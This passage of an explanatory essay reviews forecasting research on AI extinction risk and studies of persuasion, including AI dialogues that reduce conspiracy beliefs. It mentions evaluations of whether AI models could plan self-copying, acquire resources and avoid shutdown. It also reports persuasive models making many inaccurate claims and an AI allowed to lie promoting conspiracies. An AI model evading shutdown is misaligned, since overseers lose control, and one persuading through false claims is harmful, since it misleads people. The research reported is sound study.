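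The result is easier to interpret as a share of the maximum, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For the sceptic who would go from 0.1% to either 0.5% or 0.056%, the share is about 6.5%, which would have made this a very good question by the project's standards. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the institute collected forecasts on 37 questions, all but one with a 2030 deadline. The best 2030 question for the concerned group had a median share of 2.4%, and the best for the sceptics had 1.2%.

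Each person's highest-scoring question did better, with a median share of 5.3% for concerned participants and 9.5% for sceptics. These figures are probably too high, because most of the forecasts were ten-minute guesses, and picking each person's highest score out of dozens also selects scores inflated by error.

### Why the best shared crux closed so little of the gap

The strongest shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. This question was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

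Rosenberg and colleagues worked through the forecasts of the median pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of the METR finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate if METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk estimate if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

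If METR finds the abilities, both will become more worried, but Yael's estimate will rise much more, so the gap between them will widen. If METR finds nothing, Yael will become less worried and the gap will narrow. To calculate the expected gap, Rosenberg and colleagues assumed about a 22% chance that METR finds the abilities, a compromise between Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5%. The expected gap is just under 22 percentage points, about one point smaller than before. On their logarithmic measure, the disagreement shrinks by about 5%.

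All of that expected shrinkage comes from Blake's doubt that METR will find anything. Yael's estimate in 2030 will average 22.9%, the same as now, if we use Yael's probabilities, and about 21% if we use Blake's. This fits the prediction by Kartik and colleagues that people expect new information to bring others towards their own view.

The figures also show why the crux is weak. The finding would multiply Yael's odds by about 1.5 and Blake's by about 1.1, so neither regards it as strong evidence. The median sceptic finds it much stronger, and would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gives the finding only a 1% chance. To close much of the gap, a question would need an answer that both sides found informative and that at least one side thought reasonably likely to surprise the other. People who already knew of such a question would probably disagree less. Seven years of evidence may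 also be too little for a question about the next 77 years.

Concerned participants disagreed about whether the METR finding would be bad news. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was closer. Others thought it would be reassuring, because it would show that people were testing AI well enough to catch the problem, and because it might prompt governments to act.

### What each side wanted to see

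The questions that mattered most to one side often mattered little to the other. The table gives group medians, so the figures in a row may come from different people. Before participants considered any of these events, the median forecast was 0.10% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens |
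|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finding | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster from the tournament gives at least 5% to extinction from AI | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 40% |
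| American economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |

The most informative 2030 question for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would take notice if superforecasters became worried, and concerned participants if alignment researchers became less worried. Participants may just have wanted to stay in step with their peers, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they trusted their peers to change their minds only for good reasons. The median sceptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers changed their minds. One sceptic explained that those researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure why he should follow them later.

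A theoretical solution to alignment would lower the median concerned participant's forecast from 25% to 2%, but it would leave the median sceptic's at 0.10%. This is consistent, since theoretical arguments had not alarmed the sceptics in the first place. They wanted to see AI do something dangerous in the real world. Blake objected to long theoretical arguments because "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", except when the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics. Blake also complained that nobody could check the arguments about AI risk by observation or formal proof.

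Participants also considered whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of AI models adopting goals such as acquiring resources because those goals help with almost any task. The question had no value of information for the median person on either side. One sceptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed such a result, and thought more such papers would only make people less willing to let AI act on its own. Anyone who wants to persuade sceptics with a demonstration should therefore ask them beforehand which demonstration would be enough.

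### The longer run

The two sides agreed more about the distant future than about this century. Both expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median date they gave for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among sceptics.

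The sceptics gave several reasons for this long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, as driving has. Robots might improve more slowly than software. Societies might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave this outcome a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%.

Participants also estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being:

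| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of them by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The similar totals for the whole millennium suggest that many sceptics were not dismissing the danger. One considered 1% a high risk. But the similarity is of limited use, because nobody has a track record of forecasting centuries ahead, and a danger expected by 2045 calls for different action from one expected after 2200. The two sides also still disagreed widely about the worst outcomes. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period this century, and the median sceptic gave 1%.

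Participants disagreed about what very fast economic growth would imply about AI risk. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, ten of the 22 would be more worried about AI, eight would be less worried and four would not change their minds. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that very powerful AI had arrived.

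### Different ideas of the normal case

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that humanity would die out this century after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would survive alongside something more intelligent, given that so many large mammals had died out after humans reached their continents. Teshi, a participant in the concerned group, called the sceptics' way of thinking "default-success" and the concerned group's "default-failure". Soares had reversed Carlsmith's premises in the same way.

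Rosenberg and colleagues thought these were differences in worldview that went beyond AI. The concerned participants put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, and the sceptics put more in the usual pace of change. Readers of the institute's summary pointed out that the project covered only one topic, so it can't show whether the concerned participants trust long arguments in general or only this one. Another reader suggested that the difference came from the position each group was defending, since someone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while someone who doesn't can point to the record. A similar project on a different subject could help separate these explanations.

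### Selection and motives

The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, had thought about the subject and could explain their views. Such people are probably harder to persuade than most, so the result doesn't show that discussion about AI risk is generally useless. Eleven people on each side are too few to rank most of the cruxes reliably. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped to choose the concerned participants, and different participants might have had different cruxes.

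The forecasts were unstable. One question was about two AI disasters within three years, the second worse than the first. Concerned participants' median estimate of existential risk after such disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour, which was below the estimate they had started with. People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but several then lowered their estimates because politicians were paying attention.

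One reader thought the concerned side had more reason to be biased, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history, while superforecasters had little to lose by moving from 0.1% to 2%. But superforecasters may have a motive too, since their reputation depends partly on not getting carried away by dramatic predictions. As with Mr N and the drug, a motive makes someone's opinion weaker evidence without making it false. Nobody measured these motives, and each side can easily attribute one to the other.

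The same reader argued that if an argument fails to persuade people with a good record of prediction, that is a strong sign the argument isn't good enough. This depends on whether people who predict short-term questions well are also better at judging risks decades away. The institute was later able to examine that question.

### How the early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and superforecasters by more. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened:

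| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times more probable on the experts' forecasts than on the superforecasters'. The real ratio is probably much smaller, because rapid progress in language models drove all four. The outcomes are still good evidence that the experts better understood how fast AI would improve.

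This doesn't settle the argument about catastrophe. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The correlations between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. This is a weak test, because many of the questions were about rare events or slow changes, and simply predicting no change did at least as well as individual forecasters. But it leaves little support for the claim that superforecasters' general record makes their low estimates of AI risk more credible.

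Even major mathematical breakthroughs by AI might do little to reduce the disagreement between the two sides. One of the collaboration's 2030 questions was whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or the Collatz conjecture.

Both groups thought this advance in AI unlikely, the concerned group more so than the sceptics. By their own estimates, though, learning whether it happened should hardly affect their disagreement about the danger of AI. Its value of information was zero for the median sceptic and only 0.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant.

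### A larger panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a larger panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their answers from May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

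This fivefold difference does not necessarily conflict with the 2023 finding that progress in AI's abilities was a poor crux, because the 2026 scenarios describe a whole world, while the earlier questions were about single events. Rosenberg and colleagues had not asked participants what they would think if several of those events happened together, which might have changed their minds much more. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a related project, tested a method in which experts build small networks of connected questions to find the most informative ones.

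The panel also showed that superforecasters can be pessimistic about AI. Their median chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. This fits the 2023 result that the two sides differed most about extinction.

Even a short-term question can be hard to settle. The panel gave a 50% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

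### An audience at Harvard

People who knew less about the subject changed their views more in a shorter time. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

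Before and after the event, people chose a range for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate, using the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much they said they had already heard about the arguments:

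| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not just catching up with better-informed people. A simple Bayesian explanation for the difference is that people who have already heard an argument have already taken it into account, so hearing it again should change their estimates little. This also fits the 2023 collaboration, whose participants had spent much longer on the subject and changed their estimates less. The apparent fall among experts is weak evidence because it came from only two people.

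Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise, in which 29 people went up and six went down. The ratio compares the hypothesis that best fits those results with the hypothesis that upward and downward changes were equally likely. It is good evidence that the audience's answers really shifted, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous or whether the arguments caused the shift. People who had just heard a speaker warn of extinction may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. They had also chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and the speaker was one of the two people who ran the study.

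Kestin and Soares did not compare this audience with one that heard a sceptic. If newcomers who heard a sceptic had lowered their estimates by 12 points, the Harvard result would mainly show that newcomers change their minds easily, whichever side they hear.

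## Conversations that change minds

At the Harvard event, Nate Soares gave one talk to everybody, but in a conversation a persuader can answer the other person's own reasons. Researchers have studied such conversations on a forum where people record that they have changed their minds, and in experiments where AI systems argue with volunteers.

### A forum for changing one's mind

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion, explain it in at least 500 characters and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind replies with a delta (Δ) and says what changed it. In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues analysed more than 20,000 of these discussions.

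Everyone who posts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView accepts that they may be wrong, yet about 70% of posters in busy discussions awarded no delta, the forum's marker for a changed view. The first two people to reply were about three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth, and this held for newcomers too. Almost nobody who replied to the same poster five or more times in one exchange earned one. This doesn't prove that persistence puts people off, because the posters who were easy to persuade had already stopped arguing. Posts that attracted more challengers were more likely to produce a delta, but several people pressing the same line of argument did worse than one person alone.

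Tan and colleagues paired each successful reply with the most similar unsuccessful reply to the same post. The best predictor of success was how much the reply's vocabulary differed from the poster's. Successful replies used more nouns, verbs and other content words that the poster had not used. A model that used only the overlap in wording identified the successful reply in 65% of new pairs, compared with 60% for a model that used only length and 50% for guessing. Successful replies also contained more links to outside evidence and calmer language, even when Tan and colleagues cut both replies to the same length. Phrases expressing uncertainty, such as "it could be the case", were also more common in successful replies, though these replies were longer.

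New words may be a sign of new information, but Tan and colleagues don't claim that any of these features caused people to change their minds.

### Concession and evidence on the forum

Freeborn and colleagues analyzed 3,051 of these discussions to find which kinds of argument were associated with successful persuasion. They cut each discussion off at a random point and asked versions of the language model Llama 3 how likely the poster was to change their mind. They also used a language model to label the replies with ten strategies, such as conceding a point or citing evidence, and fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that relates each strategy to the odds of a delta.

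| Strategy in the reply | Coefficient | Approximate effect on the odds of a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 | × 2.4 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 | × 1.5 |
| Establishing credibility | +0.07 (not significant) | × 1.1 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 | × 0.85 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 | × 0.69 |
| Deflecting and changing the subject | −0.48 | × 0.62 |

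The last column converts the coefficients in the usual way, but it is only a rough guide because a strategy's effect in the statistical model could vary with the language model's forecast.

These are correlations, and they could arise in several ways without concessions persuading anyone. Challengers may concede more often to posters who are already being reasonable. Challengers who concede may also be asking for a smaller change. Someone who says "you're right up to a point" wants the poster to add a qualification, and a poster can award a delta for that without giving up the original opinion. Freeborn and colleagues did not control for the topic, the length of the reply or its place in the discussion, although Tan and colleagues had found that longer and earlier replies did better. The language model's forecasts were meant to capture how promising each conversation already was, but even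 after adjustment they were slightly less accurate than a reference forecast based on the average success rate.

The labels are also uncertain. People who checked 200 replies found the labels for concession and challenge convincing, but the empathy labels less convincing. The label for reasoning and evidence may cover any reply that mentions evidence, even if the reply uses it badly. This could explain why evidence appears to hurt slightly here, while links helped in Tan and colleagues' closer comparison. People who volunteer to have their opinions challenged, on a forum whose moderators enforce good manners, may also respond differently from most people in an argument.

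### Aligning background beliefs

Freeborn and colleagues propose in a companion paper that persuasion works by first aligning the background beliefs people use to interpret evidence. Their example is a poster who argues that a well-paid but unpleasant job is better than an enjoyable one that pays less. One challenger began by saying that the poster had failed to account for happiness, and did not persuade the poster. Another, whose discussion ended with a delta, agreed that moving from a fun job at $25,000 to a dull one at $70,000 would probably make him happier, then argued that extra money matters less once someone is comfortable.

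A small model supports the idea. Suppose Ruth and Tom agree that a claim has a 90% chance of being true if its source is reliable and a 30% chance if it isn't. After hearing from the source, Ruth is 80% sure it is reliable and Tom is 30% sure, so she gives the claim 78% and he gives it 48%. The gap between them on the claim is always 0.6 times the gap on the source. If Tom came to think the source 60% likely to be reliable, they would be 12 points apart on the claim instead of 30.

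The arithmetic supports settling doubts about a source before arguing about what it says, as the example of Mr N and the drug also suggested. It gives less support to concession. In the salary example, the challenger agreed that money matters, which the poster already believed. Such a concession can narrow the gap by moving the challenger. It changes the poster's mind only if it alters something the poster believes, perhaps about whether the challenger understands the question and is arguing in good faith. Nobody measured the posters' background beliefs, and Freeborn and colleagues accept that politeness, length or topic might explain the pattern instead.

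### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Experiments can test more directly what changes people's minds, because researchers decide who hears which argument. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. The AI system GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned some participants to discuss the theory with the AI and others to discuss an unrelated topic with it. In the discussions about the theory, the AI was given the participant's reasons and instructed to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. The conversations had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

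People who discussed their theory lowered their belief in it by 16.8 points more than the others did in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second, a reduction of about 20%. Their beliefs had not moved back towards the old level ten days or two months later. The conversations also reduced belief, though by less, among people who said the theory was extremely important to how they saw the world.

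In June 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about the data behind these figures. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added spurious rows to the published dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and still found a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two separate experiments.

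Other experiments have found similar effects on beliefs that people might hold for reasons of identity. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports a substantial reduction in an experiment with 1,224 Americans who held such beliefs.

### Which part of the conversation worked

A conversation with an AI differs from an ordinary argument in many ways. The AI is patient and polite, it may seem neutral, and it knows a great deal. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out which of these mattered by changing one feature at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people:

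| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
| Original version | 10.9 |
| The AI aims to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
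| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Original version | 14.6 |
| The AI sends a single message | 11.8 |
| The AI discusses an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only the version without evidence and reasoning was clearly less effective. The AI still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people who doubted the official account of the September 11 attacks to think about the victims. It was as friendly as in the original version. When the AI aimed only to inform, it showed much less warmth but gave almost as much evidence, and belief fell as much as in the original version.

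This is good evidence that facts and arguments caused most of the change in people's beliefs, but the experiments can't rule out other causes. The first one could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect, so it could have missed a smaller contribution from warmth. The version without facts also left out several things at once, including specific claims, sources and counterarguments.

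Trust in AI made some difference, but people with little trust in it still changed their minds. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin and colleagues (2025) led some participants to believe they were talking to a human expert. These participants' belief in conspiracies fell by about as much as other participants' did.

It is less clear how much the facts had to match each person's own reasons. In *Just the Facts*, every version that included evidence, even the single message, used evidence chosen for that participant, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of tailoring. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) came a little closer, with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Answering a person's particular claims worked better than stating that they were wrong, and tailoring the argument to the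 person's values worked as well as tailoring the information. But both kinds of tailored conversation included fact-checking of what the person had said. A direct test would give some people answers to their own reasons and give others equally good evidence that addressed someone else's reasons.

Participants who said they had already heard many counterarguments changed their minds about as much as those who hadn't, but at Harvard, people who knew the arguments well changed their minds less. Believers in a conspiracy theory may often have heard that it is false, or heard general objections to it, without hearing an answer to the particular facts that persuaded them. For example, someone who thinks the Apollo flag could not have stayed up without wind may never have heard that it hung from a horizontal rod.

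The effect was small compared with the strength of the evidence against many of these theories. In the second experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9. A Bayesian would make that change after seeing evidence only about twice as probable if the theory was false as if it was true. Most people still leaned towards their theory afterwards, although 23% of those who started above 50 ended below 50.

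### Public concession and private belief

The two kinds of research seem to conflict. On the forum, concession and empathy were associated with success, while reasoning and evidence were weakly associated with failure. In the experiments, evidence mattered most, and rapport had no detectable link to how much belief fell.

Deltas and the experiments' ratings may measure different things. A delta is a public admission, addressed to the person who won the argument. Someone might privately accept a harsh critic's point but refuse to say so, yet award a delta to a critic who had first agreed with them. In that case, conceding a point would make people more willing to admit a change of mind, without making the change itself more likely. The experiments asked for a private rating on a screen, which nobody would be embarrassed to give. Telling participants to expect a debate made no detectable difference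 to their ratings.

Conceding a point may also make people more willing to read the rest of an argument. A poster with dozens of replies can ignore the rude ones, whereas people in a paid experiment have to stay until the end. If so, courtesy would matter in real life even if it doesn't make an argument more persuasive to someone who has already agreed to read it. The AI was also never hostile. Calling the exchange a debate changed participants' expectations but not the AI's behavior, so these experiments don't contradict the earlier finding that vitriolic arguments can make people more extreme.

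The people and subjects also differed. Human challengers on the forum may have had little evidence to offer, and many opinions there, such as the one about jobs and salaries, depend on values that facts can't settle. Conspiracy theories involve factual claims, and the AI often had strong evidence against them.

The conflict is therefore weaker than it looks. The experiments are better evidence about what changes beliefs because each person received a randomly chosen argument. The forum data show what is correlated with people saying they changed their minds, but can't establish that aligning background beliefs was the reason. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly vary whether a challenger concedes a point, then compare the poster's public reply with a private rating.

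### Persuading and informing

Persuading people means moving them towards a conclusion the speaker has chosen, while informing them means giving them evidence that helps them reach the right one. When an AI argues against a false theory, a fall in people's belief in it counts as success on both. But an AI that argues for whichever side it is given can persuade people without informing them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 British adults of left-wing and right-wing positions on 707 political issues. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Instructions to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents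 a position in terms of the listener's values, did worse than that simple instruction, as did deep canvassing, a method based on sustained and respectful conversation.

Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than one point. This is some evidence against a large benefit from tailoring, but the comparison is imperfect because even a model without that information could tailor its replies to what the person wrote.

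The number of factual claims predicted persuasiveness much better. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points. But models that made more claims also tended to make more false ones. When one version of GPT-4o used the facts-and-evidence strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. In the combinations of model, training and instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

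The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model told to produce many facts runs short of true ones. Still, a listener couldn't look up all the claims while taking part in the conversation, even if each was legible by itself. The same version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims in a typical conversation when it relied on facts, and conversations in the study lasted about nine minutes on average.

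### When the AI argues for the conspiracy

A follow-up, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), tested whether truth gives the persuader any advantage. An AI with permission to lie argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the average change was not consistently larger when it argued against the theory. People who heard the case for the theory rated the AI as more informative than did those who heard the case against it, and trusted AI more afterwards.

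Feeling well informed is a poor sign of having learned something true. An impressive list of facts, like a slogan or a moving story, is weak evidence if the speaker could have produced one for either side. A listener has to know whether the facts are true and whether the speaker has left out facts that support the other side.

Truth did have some advantages. Arguments against the conspiracy theories produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguments for them. When the researchers told the AI to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting the theories. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Scott Alexander argued that logical debate favours the side that is right, but these results suggest that this is true only if the speaker can't make up the evidence.

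Speakers seem to lose little by trying only to inform people, not persuade them. In *Just the Facts*, the AI that only tried to inform did as well as the one that tried to persuade, though the evidence strongly favoured its side on the questions tested.

### Claims without decisive facts

Facts couldn't settle many of the political issues in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, but information still changed people's opinions. The models persuaded people toward positions on both sides, so a change in opinion didn't show that someone had moved closer to a correct answer.

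The changes may also be less stable. In the political study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, whereas the change in conspiracy beliefs had not faded after two months. Learning that the main reason for a belief was false may have a more lasting effect than hearing good points about housing policy, which can be offset by whatever the person hears next. The studies differed in too many other ways to confirm this.

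Conspiracy theories about very recent events are an intermediate case, because investigators have had little time to establish what happened. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that such conversations with a chatbot can reduce belief in a theory that is still emerging.

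An AI can show that someone's evidence is weak without citing a decisive fact. In *Just the Facts*, about a fifth of GPT-5.2's claims concerned logic or standards of evidence, for example that a motive to do something isn't evidence of having done it. Arguments like these can also help with hard-to-test claims. They work best when someone assigns a high probability to one specific story on poor grounds, and they may have less effect when both sides have already considered the weaknesses in their own cases.

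The forecasters and AI researchers in the 2023 collaboration were in that position. They had spent weeks on each other's arguments, and neither side had a fact like the rod in the Apollo flag that the other had missed. An AI that answered each sceptic's own reasons might still have found errors or forgotten evidence, but the conspiracy experiments are little help in estimating how many.

These experiments also tested persuasion in only one direction. The AI defended a conclusion, and the researchers measured how much participants changed their minds. In a dispute about a hard-to-test claim, nobody yet knows who should change their mind. A better test of a method for such disputes would use questions whose answers the researchers know but the participants don't, give each person part of the evidence, and measure whether both ended up closer to the truth.
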